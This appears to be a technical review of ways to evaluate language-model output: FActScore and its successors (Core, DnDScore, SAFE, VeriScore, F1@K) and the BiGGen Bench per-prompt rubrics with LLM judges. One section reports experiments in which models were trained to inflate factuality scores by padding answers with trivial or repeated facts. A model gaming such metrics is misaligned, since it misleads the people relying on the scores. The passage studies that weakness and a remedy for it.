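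The same judge would give 47.6% to a model with a true score of 42.5%, which is 5.1 points too high, and 66.5% to one with a true score of 71.5%, which is 5.0 points too low. The errors differ because the models produce different proportions of true and false facts, even though the judge is equally accurate on each kind for both models. Such a judge makes weak models look better and strong ones worse, but anyone who knew how often it accepts true facts and how often it accepts false ones could correct for this. In practice, these rates also vary between response models, because some write text that is harder to check.

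In a very small test outside biographies, the automatic score had a larger error than the main reported error. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT summarise ten papers on language technology and checked the summaries against a collection of such papers. The automatic score was 73.6% and the human score was 66.2%, an error of 7.4 points.

### Accuracy on single facts

An appendix to the FActScore paper tests the verdicts themselves, using the facts that annotators had corrected. It reports F1 scores for finding unsupported facts.

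| Source of the labels | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Not-supported" | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| Random labels | 52.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA, with passages | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA, with passages and second check | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT, with passages | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| ChatGPT, with passages and second check | 86.6 | 77.8 | 60.8 |

ChatGPT with passages was the best judge of single facts for all three response models, although LLaMA with the second check came closer to the average scores of two of them. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting facts that it should have rejected, so they added up. LLaMA made more mistakes, but they largely cancelled out. ChatGPT is therefore the better choice for marking doubtful statements in a biography, even where LLaMA gives a more accurate overall score.

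The first row is a baseline for the F1 scores, a program that labels every fact "Not-supported". It gets 71.4 on InstructGPT's biographies because more than half of the facts there lack support, so the ChatGPT judge's 87.5 is less impressive than it seems. Unsupported facts are rarer in PerplexityAI's text, and the best F1 score there was only 65.8. If false alarms and misses were equally common, about a third of the flagged facts would be supported and about a third of the unsupported ones would be missed.

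A judge that read more accurately would avoid only some of these errors. Of 30 wrong verdicts ChatGPT reached when given passages, 70% occurred because the passages contained no direct evidence. To reject the claim that an actor appeared in a certain film, for example, a checker may have to read the whole article and notice that the film is missing. Irrelevant passages caused another 17% of the errors, and ChatGPT misjudged the right passage in only 3%.

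Checking facts against more pages doesn't necessarily make the scores more accurate. When Braslavski and colleagues added Wikipedia search results to each subject's own article, GPT-5's score for the most popular disasters fell from 0.88 to 0.76. The article still supported the same facts, but the judge is given only the five highest-ranked paragraphs, so paragraphs from other pages probably displaced useful ones or led it to wrong verdicts.

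Later tests of other fact checkers suggest that a checker's errors often don't cancel out. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five checkers on 11 human-labelled datasets of claims and source documents. On a set of interview summaries, all five had similar accuracy (68% to 72%, averaged over supported and unsupported claims), but GPT-4 Turbo and two others underestimated how often the models being checked made unsupported claims, while the other two overestimated it. On a different dataset, all five generally overestimated it. A user therefore can't know in advance whether a checker will overestimate or underestimate unsupported claims in new text.

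Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore, a later measure that checks claims against web search results, errs mainly by rejecting correct claims. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so it probably underestimates how much of a text is correct.

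### OpenFActScore and other replacements

Even the version of the original software that uses LLaMA as the judge needs InstructGPT to split the text, and OpenAI has withdrawn InstructGPT. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rewrote the software so that any suitable model on Hugging Face can do the splitting or the judging. They tested four open models on the 2023 annotations.

To test splitting, they measured how close in meaning each generated fact was to the nearest fact in the human list. Google's Gemma scored 0.867 and Olmo 0.864, ahead of Llama 3.1 (0.813) and Qwen (0.619), which tended to explain its thinking instead of just listing facts. They chose Olmo because its developers have also published its training data. The test is rather lenient, since a model can leave out half the facts and still score well on the rest.

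For checking, the four models gave these scores:

| Source of the labels | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% | |
| Gemma | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8% | 49.7% | 52.6% | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% | 55.6 |

Gemma had the smallest total error, close to those of the two preferred procedures from 2023 (11.7 for LLaMA with the second check and 12.7 for ChatGPT with passages). Like the invented judge above, it scored the weakest response model too high and the strongest too low. Qwen's score for InstructGPT was within 0.3 points of the human score, but its score for PerplexityAI was 18.9 points too low, so a test on InstructGPT alone would have made Qwen look nearly perfect.

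Lage and Ostermann then used Olmo as the splitter and Gemma as the checker to score biographies by ten models, which Min and colleagues had already scored automatically. The new scores had a correlation above 0.99 with those from each of the two original procedures, one with ChatGPT as the judge and the other with LLaMA. The models ranked in the same order as under the ChatGPT judge. The ranking under the LLaMA judge differed only at the top, where ChatGPT was just ahead of GPT-4.

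OpenFActScore's scores were much lower, though. It gave GPT-4 50.1%, compared with 73.1% from the ChatGPT judge and 59.9% from the LLaMA judge. A uniform shift in scores doesn't affect a correlation, and a high correlation is easier to reach when the models range from very weak to strong, as they did here. OpenFActScore can thus replace the original for ranking models that differ this much in quality, but its scores aren't comparable with the 2023 ones.

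It isn't clear why the scores fell so far. Gemma overrated both ChatGPT and InstructGPT on the facts that annotators had corrected. On facts that Olmo extracted from biographies of different people, ChatGPT scored only 46.5% and InstructGPT 35.9%. Olmo may have split the text into more facts that Gemma rejected, but the biographies changed too, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the splitter.

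Changing the language also causes problems. Braslavski and colleagues machine-translated the facts and Wikipedia pages from the FActScore data into Chinese and had a Qwen model check the facts. The average score was 53.9%, compared with 61.7% from the human labels. Some of the difference may come from the translation, which could have altered a fact or its evidence.

Researchers still use the name FActScore for procedures that differ from the original in several ways. *It's All Training* (2026) describes one that uses DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and prompts the response model for what it knows about each of 500 subjects. It calculates uncertainty by resampling whole subjects instead of single facts, which is sensible because facts within one response tend to be right or wrong together, and treating them as independent would understate the uncertainty.

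Companies also use the FActScore prompts without reporting a FActScore. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking on these prompts without web browsing and, in a second chart, 1.0% with browsing. Subtracting 3.7 from 100 doesn't give a score comparable to ChatGPT's 58.3% from 2023, because OpenAI's rates count errors instead of supported facts and the original InstructGPT splitter is no longer available.

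## What FActScore misses and how later measures changed it

FActScore checks only the facts that a text states, so a response model can raise its score by stating fewer facts or by adding ones that are hard to get wrong. The score also depends on how a program splits the text into facts and which source it checks them against. Since 2024, researchers have developed several measures that each correct some of these weaknesses.

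### Omissions and refusals

FActScore measures factual precision, so a biography can score well while leaving out important facts. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes how she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. FActScore also ignores prompts that a model declines to answer, so a model can raise its score by refusing the hard ones.

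Min and colleagues advise publishing the share of prompts that the model declined and the average number of facts per response alongside the score. In their tests of two open models from 2023, Alpaca 65B answered every prompt, with an average of 17.1 facts, while Vicuna 7B answered 91.0% of the prompts, with an average of 45.6 facts. With ChatGPT as the judge model, their FActScores were 55.6% and 38.9%. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 10 supported and 8 unsupported facts per prompt for Alpaca, and 16 supported and 25 unsupported for Vicuna. Alpaca is more reliable, but FActScore doesn't show that Vicuna provides more correct information.

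The published definition of FActScore has no term for length, but the software applies a length penalty. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) mentions this penalty when explaining why its own measure has none. Two published FActScores may therefore not be comparable if only one includes the penalty. The penalty can discourage very short answers, but it doesn't account for what a long answer leaves out.

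### Padding with safe facts

Suppose a biography states 20 facts and the source supports 12 of them, for a score of 60%. If the response model adds ten trivial truths, such as "She was a person", the source supports 22 of 30 facts and the score rises to 73%, even though the biography still contains all eight unsupported facts.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed that models can learn to do this. They wrote a few sample biographies full of obvious statements and others that repeated easy facts. They had Mistral 7B, a small open model, generate more of both kinds, then trained copies of Mistral and of GPT-2, a much weaker model, on these texts. The table shows the trained models' scores with and without Core, their remedy.

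| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2's text scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies, though it conveyed almost no information. Repetition helped GPT-2 much less, probably because a model has to produce at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it.

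In a second test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported facts in normal biographies, then added sentences from the trained models. With enough added sentences, the falsified biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but not when the researchers used Core.

Core works between the splitting and the checking. It first gives each fact a weight for how informative it is:

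*weight = −log P(fact, given what is obvious about any such subject)*

For biographies, the obvious statements include that the person exists and breathes. A trained model estimates the probability *P*. A fact with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01 (using natural logarithms), while one with a probability of 0.05 gets 3.0. Core then selects the set of facts with the largest total weight in which no fact implies another. It also limits the share of facts that don't follow from the original sentence. The judge model checks only the selected facts.

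This selection also prevents a model from gaining credit by listing every possibility. If a response claims that a coin landed on both heads and tails, checking the two claims separately gives 50%. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the score is 0%.

In the padded biography, Core would ideally remove the ten trivial facts and return the score to 60%. But Jiang and colleagues tested only whether scores behaved sensibly, not whether they agreed with human labels. On ordinary medical answers, Core lowered the score from 83.4% to 71.3%, and it is unclear which figure is more accurate. Jiang and colleagues also warn that Core may not stop other ways of gaming the score. Core does not penalize omissions, so a biography with only three facts, all informative and correct, still scores 100%.

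Redundant facts seem to matter less when a model isn't optimized to raise its score. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) applied Core to the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 models. The average number of facts fell from 43.5 to 24.0, but the average score fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%. Redundancy is a greater risk when developers use FActScore as a training target, which some had already done by 2024.

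### One text, many ways to split it

The number of facts counted in a text depends on the program that splits it. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner and colleagues ran several splitting methods on the same 6,000 biographies with the same judge. The table shows four of the methods.

| Splitting method | Facts per biography | Facts that follow from the sentence | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
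| Prompt from WiCE, a fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Original FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| PredPatt, which uses sentence grammar | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| The researchers' own prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

Splitting a biography into more facts doesn't necessarily change the score. The WiCE prompt and the researchers' own prompt both gave 33.0%, although one produced more than twice as many facts as the other. PredPatt's low score comes at least partly from facts that weren't in the biographies, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

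A bad splitter can change the ranking of the response models. With the original prompt, GPT-4 scored 55.9%, ChatGPT 52.2% and Alpaca 65B 46.9%. With PredPatt, GPT-4 came last at 35.6%, behind ChatGPT at 36.8% and Alpaca at 36.5%. GPT-4's sentences may have been harder for PredPatt to split.

Wanner and colleagues recommend removing every fact that doesn't follow from the original sentence. This raised the average score with the original prompt from 35.3% to 38.0%, and ChatGPT's from 52.2% to 59.9%. Some of ChatGPT's gain may be due to refusals. The data included replies such as apologies for having no information, and the programs had split these into "facts" too.

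They also prefer the method that produces the most facts supported by the original sentences, since smaller facts show more precisely where an error is. Their own prompt produced 42.3 of those facts per biography, compared with 31.7 for the original prompt. But very fine splitting produces trivial facts like "Schindler's List is a film".

### Facts that lose their context

Splitting a text into separate facts can also make a fact ambiguous. "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" is true of some sitcoms and false of others. The original FActScore prompt names the subject of the biography, which helps identify "he" or "she" but not "the sitcom" or "the school's newspaper".

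One remedy, called decontextualisation, is to have a model rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone. The rewritten fact then contains more than one piece of information, and an error in the added part can make the whole statement false. For example, one biography correctly said that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career, but the rewriting added another wrestler's real name, so the judge rejected the statement.

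DnDScore gives the judge model both versions, and asks it to check only the short fact and to use the longer one as context. This changed the verdict on Guerrera back to true. With their own splitter, the DnDScore researchers got the following scores for the same biographies:

| What the judge checks | Context it receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Short facts | None | 33.0% |
| Rewritten facts | None | 46.0% |
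| Short facts | The original sentence | 41.5% |
| Short facts | The rewritten fact | 46.4% |
| Facts split from a rewritten sentence | The rewritten sentence | 61.5% |

Wanner and colleagues tested a version that splits and rewrites in one step. They found that adding context changed 16.5% of verdicts from false to true and only 0.5% from true to false.

The researchers interpret this as correct facts becoming easier to verify, and missing names seem to be a major cause. When the judge checked rewritten facts instead of short ones, about half of the verdicts that changed to true were for facts in which a pronoun had been replaced. But the added context comes from the response being checked, and the judge was a small LLaMA model that may sometimes have mistaken it for evidence. The researchers didn't compare the verdicts with human labels, so it is unclear whether 61.5% is closer to the truth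 than 33.0%.

### Text that contains more than facts

FActScore assumes that a program can check every statement in a text. This isn't quite true even of biographies. Of 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI that Min and colleagues examined, five were subjective, often because the system had copied praise or opinions from Wikipedia. Answers to everyday questions contain much more that can't be checked this way, such as advice, jokes and hypothetical examples.

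SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extends fact checking to other subjects. Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. Some prompts ask about particular objects, such as people or places, and others about broad concepts. SAFE splits the response into individual facts with a prompt based on FActScore's, rewrites vague facts and drops those it classifies as irrelevant. A model then writes Google queries for each remaining fact, in several rounds if necessary, and decides whether the results support the fact.

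In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticise SAFE for still extracting statements that nobody can check, such as "I am 1000% better". Their measure, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as time and place. The extracting model sees the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace pronouns with names as it extracts each claim. VeriScore then uses the claim itself as a Google query, and a judge model reads up to ten results and decides whether they support the claim.

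VeriScore's extractor seems to distinguish factual text from other text fairly well. It found 2.31 claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books but only 0.03 in creative stories. Three annotators compared claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because Song and colleagues left out its relevance check to save time and money.

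Checking the claims was harder. Human annotators labelled 320 claims using the search results, and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42.2% inconclusive. VeriScore combines the last two groups into "unsupported", so about 94% of the unsupported claims in this sample were inconclusive. One of these was the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. None of the search results mentioned both the tigers and the era.

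Claims outside biographies are also longer. In samples of 200, FActScore's facts averaged 7 words, while VeriScore's claims from answers to general questions averaged 12. A search result is less likely to confirm every part of a long claim, so a low VeriScore may result from complicated subject matter as well as false statements.

### F1@K and the reward for length

SAFE and VeriScore both use F1@K, which combines precision with a simple form of recall. For a response with *C* claims, of which *S* are supported:

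*precision P = S / C*

*recall R = the smaller of S / K and 1*

*F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0*

*K* is the number of supported claims a response needs for full recall. The table applies the formula, with *K* = 20, to the biography from the padding example and to a very short one.

| Response | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biography | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
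| With ten trivial truths added | 30 | 22 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Five facts, all correct | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

F1@K penalises very short answers, so the five-fact biography no longer gets a perfect score. But it rewards padding more than precision alone does. Adding the ten trivial truths raises precision by 13 points and F1@20 by 25, because they also count towards recall. The formula also counts supported claims without weighting them by importance, so a biography of Mary I could reach full recall without explaining how she became queen.

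Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs. They compared two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo. The one averaging about 16 sentences per response had an average VeriScore of 56.0, while the one averaging fewer than 9 had 43.5. They attribute the gap to recall.

The choice of *K* also affects the score a lot. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on LongFact with *K* = 64 and 66.4 with *K* = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that test, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5, which would correspond to about 39 supported facts per answer, well short of 64.

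VeriScore sets *K* separately for each kind of prompt, using the median number of claims across responses from all the tested models. *K* was 32 for LongFact and 11 for a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Adding a model that makes more claims can therefore lower the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead describes *K* as the median number of supported claims. If the median response contained 26 claims, 14 of them supported, its F1@K would be 0.54 under the first definition and 0.70 under the second.

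Another way to discourage padding is to subtract points for length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a penalty for HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers. Answers lose 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. The penalty applies to useful detail as well as padding.

### Wikipedia or the web

FActScore counts true facts as errors when Wikipedia omits them. SAFE searches the web, so it can find evidence for some of these facts. In the Core experiments, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 54.0% with FActScore and 61.7% with SAFE. SAFE also rewrites vague facts, so web search may not account for the whole difference.

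*FactAlign* (2024) replaces SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search to save money, and reports that this changed the results very little. The correlation with the original SAFE was 0.93 for the number of supported facts and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones, though these correlations don't show that the scores were the same.

Web search makes scores harder to compare over time because the search results change. A response could get a different score next year even if neither it nor the judge model has changed. *HalluLens* recommends LongFact for checking against current information, but uses fixed sources for its own test of whether models depart from their training data.

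### Measures in use in 2025 and 2026

VeriScore was still in use in 2026, with newer underlying models. *Only Say What You Know* uses it as the main measure and runs it with GPT-5. The original version prompted OpenAI models, which cost $1,038 for 400 responses, so Song and colleagues trained open models to replace them. Extracting the claims from 400 responses still took about four hours on one graphics processor. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster successor.

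The evidence on VeriScore's accuracy is mixed. The best open judge that Song and colleagues trained had an F1 score of 0.84 against human labels. However, Amatya and colleagues found VeriScore's rejections much less reliable than its acceptances.

*MedScore* (2025) adapts claim splitting to medical answers. It compares its splits with those of FActScore and VeriScore using the same checking methods, and finds that the choice of checking method also changes the score greatly. A better splitter alone therefore won't make results from different studies comparable.

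The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI used the FActScore and LongFact prompts with its own checking procedure. OpenAI's o3 model first lists the factual claims relevant to the prompt. Another instance of o3 then uses web browsing to check them in batches of ten and marks each one true, false or unsure. This avoids several of FActScore's problems, because the checker isn't limited to Wikipedia and is given the original prompt and response along with the claims. But the resulting error rate still doesn't account for omissions.

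In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart in the system card, gpt-5-thinking has an error rate of 1.1% on LongFact's concept prompts and 1.4% on its object prompts, compared with 3.7% on the FActScore biographies. The seven models in the chart ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on concepts and from 3.7% to 37.7% on biographies, so questions about individual people still separated the models much better than questions about broad concepts. With browsing, gpt-5-thinking's two LongFact rates fell to 0.7% and 0.8%, according to *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

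OpenAI also published the number of correct claims for prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, much as Min and colleagues had advised. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% of o3's. Per response, gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims and o3 made 7.7. These averages imply about 0.3 incorrect claims per response for gpt-5-thinking and about 1.1 for o3, so gpt-5-thinking improved mostly by making fewer errors rather than by saying less.

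OpenAI reports that human checkers agreed with the judge on 75% of the claims from these conversations. When its staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to identify errors correctly more often than the humans. This supports using the judge, although OpenAI was reviewing its own system. The 75% figure doesn't apply directly to the LongFact and FActScore results, which came from a different procedure.

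By September 2026, OpenAI had changed its test again. For the hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra system card, it took conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model, and measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. The section contains no LongFact or FActScore results. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These conversations are unusually error-prone, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The selection may also favour Astra, since earlier models had already failed in these cases.

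## A separate rubric for every prompt: BiGGen Bench

BiGGen Bench gives the judge model a different rubric for each of its 765 prompts, because what makes an answer good depends on the prompt. A travel plan, repaired code or a guess at what a story character will do next can fail without stating anything false, so a fact checker is of little use for judging it.

BiGGen Bench tests nine capabilities: instruction following, grounding (keeping to the instructions and material supplied), reasoning, planning, refinement (improving a draft after feedback), multilingual tasks, safety, theory of mind (working out what other people believe or feel) and tool use. In one grounding prompt, the system message allows the response model to use metaphors from nature, and the user asks how to become a better writer. The criterion is whether the answer is creative and contains such a metaphor. In a multilingual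 prompt, the task is to translate a Korean saying into English, and the criterion also requires an explanation of why a literal translation might sound awkward.

The response model sees a system message and an input, but not the reference answer or the rubric.

### Marking an answer

In one reasoning prompt, the model must find, without running code, the product *xyz* of three positive integers for which *x*² + *y*² + *z*² = 560. The criterion for this prompt is whether the solution substitutes the variables several times to reduce the 560.

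The substitution works because an even square is a multiple of 4 and an odd square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so three squares can add up to a multiple of 4 only if all three numbers are even. Writing *x* = 2*a*, *y* = 2*b* and *z* = 2*c* gives *a*² + *b*² + *c*² = 140. This is also a multiple of 4, so halving the numbers again gives three squares that add up to 35, which is 1 + 9 + 25. The original numbers are therefore four times 1, 3 and 5, which are 4, 12 and 20, and their product is 960.

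The table compares two rubrics for this problem. The first paraphrases the "logical robustness" rubric from *FLASK*, an earlier method by Seonghyeon Ye and colleagues (2023) that scores answers on 12 general skills. The second uses the prompt's real criterion, but its five descriptions are invented to show how a BiGGen Bench rubric works.

| Score | General rubric for logical robustness | Illustrative rubric for this prompt |
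|---|---|---|
| 1 | The logic is completely incoherent | No relevant reasoning |
| 2 | Major inconsistencies or errors | Relevant reasoning, but no substitution |
| 3 | Some inconsistencies or errors, none significant | One substitution, reaching 140 |
| 4 | Sound, but ignores some edge cases | Two substitutions, reaching 35, then a slip |
| 5 | Flawless, and covers all edge cases | Two substitutions and the correct product |

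The solution above gets a 5 under both rubrics. Suppose a second answer makes both substitutions but forgets to convert the numbers back, and gives the product as 15. It gets a 4 under the rubric for this prompt. The general rubric leaves more to the judge, who could give it a 2 or a 3 depending on how serious the slip seems.

A third answer might find 4, 12 and 20 by checking all the squares below 560 in order. Its logic is complete, so it could get a 5 under the general rubric, but it gets a 2 under the specific one. A rubric written for one prompt can thus require its author's favourite method even when another is just as correct.

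### GPT-4 wrote half of the prompts

Eighteen of the paper's authors each took one capability and wrote 25 prompts for five tasks. Ten native speakers of languages such as Korean, Kazakh, Arabic and Spanish wrote the multilingual prompts. The first author then removed 23 tasks whose prompts were mostly confusing or too easy, which left 385 prompts across 77 tasks, five for each task.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to double this number to 770. For each new prompt, GPT-4 wrote five candidates based on the human-written examples, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest similarity in meaning.

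The authors then checked prompts they had not written themselves, looking at the difficulty, the fit with the task, the reference answer and the rubric. They revised a prompt if one of its two checkers objected and dropped it if both did. They dropped five prompts this way. The paper says that each of the eighteen checkers reviewed 50 prompts, which makes 900 checks, but checking every prompt twice would take 1,540. Each checker covered two capabilities, so the 50 may be the number of prompts per capability.

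At least one mistake got through. A refinement prompt shown in the paper asks the model to fix a function that should find the missing number in a list. According to the prompt, the faulty code returns −1.0, but it would return −2.0. The mistake is harmless because the fix is the same either way.

For half of the prompts, people apparently only checked and revised what GPT-4 had drafted, so the rubrics are less hand-made than later descriptions suggest. *SPRI* (2025) describes them as manually curated, and Lee (2025), in the LG AI Research post *NAACL 2025 Best Paper Award: BiGGen Bench*, writes that human experts had to create one for each prompt. Using GPT-4's drafts could favour response models that write like GPT-4, since some of the reference answers may be in its style. Comparing each model's scores on the two halves would help to show whether this happens.

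### Why the judge sees one answer at a time

The judge model writes feedback on each response before scoring it. The prompt template comes from Prometheus, a family of open models trained to judge text against a rubric.

Kim and colleagues scored responses from 103 models this way with five judges: two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Prometheus 2 and a further trained Prometheus 2. Chat models received only the prompt. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, received three worked examples before the prompt. The researchers left out the multilingual prompts for base models, which tended to reply in English regardless of the prompt. The overall averages therefore exclude the multilingual scores. They also exclude three tasks that the researchers considered subjective, such as moral dilemmas.

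The alternative to direct scoring is to show the judge two responses and ask which is better. The researchers rejected this because they would have to compare every new model with the existing ones. With 103 models already tested, comparing one more with all of them on all 765 prompts would take 78,795 judgments, whereas direct scoring takes 765. A benchmark can reduce the work by comparing every model with the same opponent, but the results then depend on which opponent it uses.

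Direct scoring allows only five possible scores, so many responses of different quality will tie. The judge also can't use one response to notice what another has left out.

### Agreement with human raters

People rated responses from four models: Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B Instruct, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo. For multilingual prompts, they rated responses from six models. The paper reports 3,236 rated responses, although the separate counts in its appendix (2,780 and 420) add up to 3,200.

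The table gives the Pearson correlation between each judge's scores and the human ratings. The last column shows how well the human raters agreed with each other in a qualifying test, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Capability | Prometheus 2 | Prometheus 2, further trained | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4-Turbo | Majority of five judges | Human agreement in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.413 | 0.620 | 0.624 | 0.647 | 0.646 | 0.895 |
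| Grounding | 0.526 | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.718 | 0.715 | 0.592 |
| Reasoning | 0.517 | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.695 | 0.674 | 0.636 |
| Planning | 0.607 | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.678 | 0.708 | 0.645 |
| Refinement | 0.421 | 0.516 | 0.561 | 0.578 | 0.575 | 0.634 |
| Multilingual | 0.459 | 0.554 | 0.554 | 0.574 | 0.611 | not given |
| Safety | 0.516 | 0.691 | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.687 | 0.708 |
| Theory of mind | 0.371 | 0.441 | 0.463 | 0.478 | 0.497 | 0.656 |
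| Tool use | 0.412 | 0.441 | 0.446 | 0.551 | 0.529 | 0.734 |
| Average | 0.471 | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0.623 | 0.627 | |

Lee calls GPT-4-Turbo's correlation of 0.623 strong consistency with human judgment. Its square is 0.39, so a straight-line relation with the judge's scores accounts for about two fifths of the variation in the human ratings. The judge's scores are useful for comparing averages over hundreds of prompts, but a single score can easily be wrong.

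The majority vote averaged only 0.004 higher than GPT-4-Turbo and beat it on only three of the nine capabilities. The five votes were far from independent, since two came from versions of GPT-4 and a third from a model trained on GPT-4's judgments.

Theory of mind had the lowest correlation, possibly because the responses differed little in quality. GPT-4-Turbo's scores for open chat models had a standard deviation of 0.91 on these prompts, compared with 1.34 on grounding, and a narrow spread usually lowers a correlation. Narrow spread doesn't explain the low correlations for tool use, where the standard deviation was 1.21.

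The choice of raters complicates all these results. Kim and colleagues recruited 102 people online and kept 27. To qualify, people had to give scores in a test that had a correlation of at least 0.6 with those of GPT-4-1106, one of the five judges. The rule was meant to exclude careless raters, and none of 1,000 simulated raters who always gave scores close to 3 passed. But it may also have excluded careful people who disagreed with GPT-4, in which case the results would overstate how closely GPT-4 and similar judges agree with people.

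The figures for agreement between humans come from this test, in which three or four people per capability rated 28 to 40 items. They don't show how well the raters agreed in the main study. They also poorly predict how well the model judges did, since grounding had the lowest human agreement in the test but GPT-4-Turbo's highest correlation. For the multilingual prompts, the people who wrote the prompts also rated the responses.

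### Training a cheaper judge

Developers often run the same test many times while building a model, and paying for GPT-4 each time is expensive. Kim and colleagues therefore trained Prometheus 2 further on 50,490 of GPT-4-1106's judgments of responses from 66 models. Its average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.471 to 0.577, about the same as Claude 3 Opus's.

After further training, the judge's scores correlated far more strongly with those of its teacher, GPT-4-1106, than with human ratings. Its correlation with GPT-4-1106 rose from 0.688 to 0.836 on the other 37 response models. The judge could therefore have learned any systematic mistakes that GPT-4 makes on these rubrics.

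The responses in the human comparison may also not have been new to the judge. According to the text, all four human-rated models were among the 37 left out of training. But a list in the appendix marks three of them, both Mistral models and Llama 2, as training models. The list may be wrong, since it marks only 60 training models, not 66. If it is right, the judge had already trained on GPT-4's scores for many of the responses in the test.

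On another dataset, FLASK, the judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.555 to 0.649, which makes it less likely that the judge had only memorised BiGGen Bench. The correlation for GPT-4-1106 was 0.679.

Repeated sampling helped too. Taking the majority of three answers from the original Prometheus 2, instead of a single answer, raised its result from 0.471 to 0.502, but taking five raised it only to 0.503. The further trained version reached 0.607 with either three or five answers.

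### General, domain and per-prompt criteria

To test whether separate rubrics were worth the effort, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and the further trained Prometheus 2 score responses using three kinds of criteria. The general criteria came from MT-Bench, a test for chatbots, and covered qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The domain criteria were FLASK's rubrics, such as the one for logical robustness. The third kind was BiGGen Bench's own rubrics.

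Both judges' scores correlated best with human ratings when they used the per-prompt rubrics. With these rubrics, the further trained Prometheus 2 had a higher correlation than GPT-4-Turbo had with the general criteria. This Prometheus model averaged 0.577 in the main results, so GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with the general criteria was probably below 0.577, compared with 0.623 with the per-prompt rubrics.

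The comparison favours the per-prompt rubrics, however, because the human raters used them too, as *SPRI* notes. If a rubric asks for substitution and the human marks down a correct solution that doesn't use it, a judge with general criteria will disagree with the human even if its assessment is reasonable. The experiment therefore shows that a judge should use the same criteria as the people it is meant to imitate, but not that those criteria capture quality better. To test this, other people would have to rate the same responses without seeing the rubrics.

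The domain criteria did worse than the general ones, which is surprising because *FLASK* had reported that finer criteria make evaluation more reliable. Kim and colleagues suspect that the order of work matters, since FLASK's developers started with 12 skills and matched them to suitable existing prompts, whereas BiGGen Bench started with prompts and added criteria afterwards. A FLASK skill may therefore fit a BiGGen prompt badly. A domain rubric can also direct the judge to the wrong quality, while a general instruction mentions several. For example, a rubric about logical consistency doesn't check whether a response to the shoe-size prompt warns the customer.

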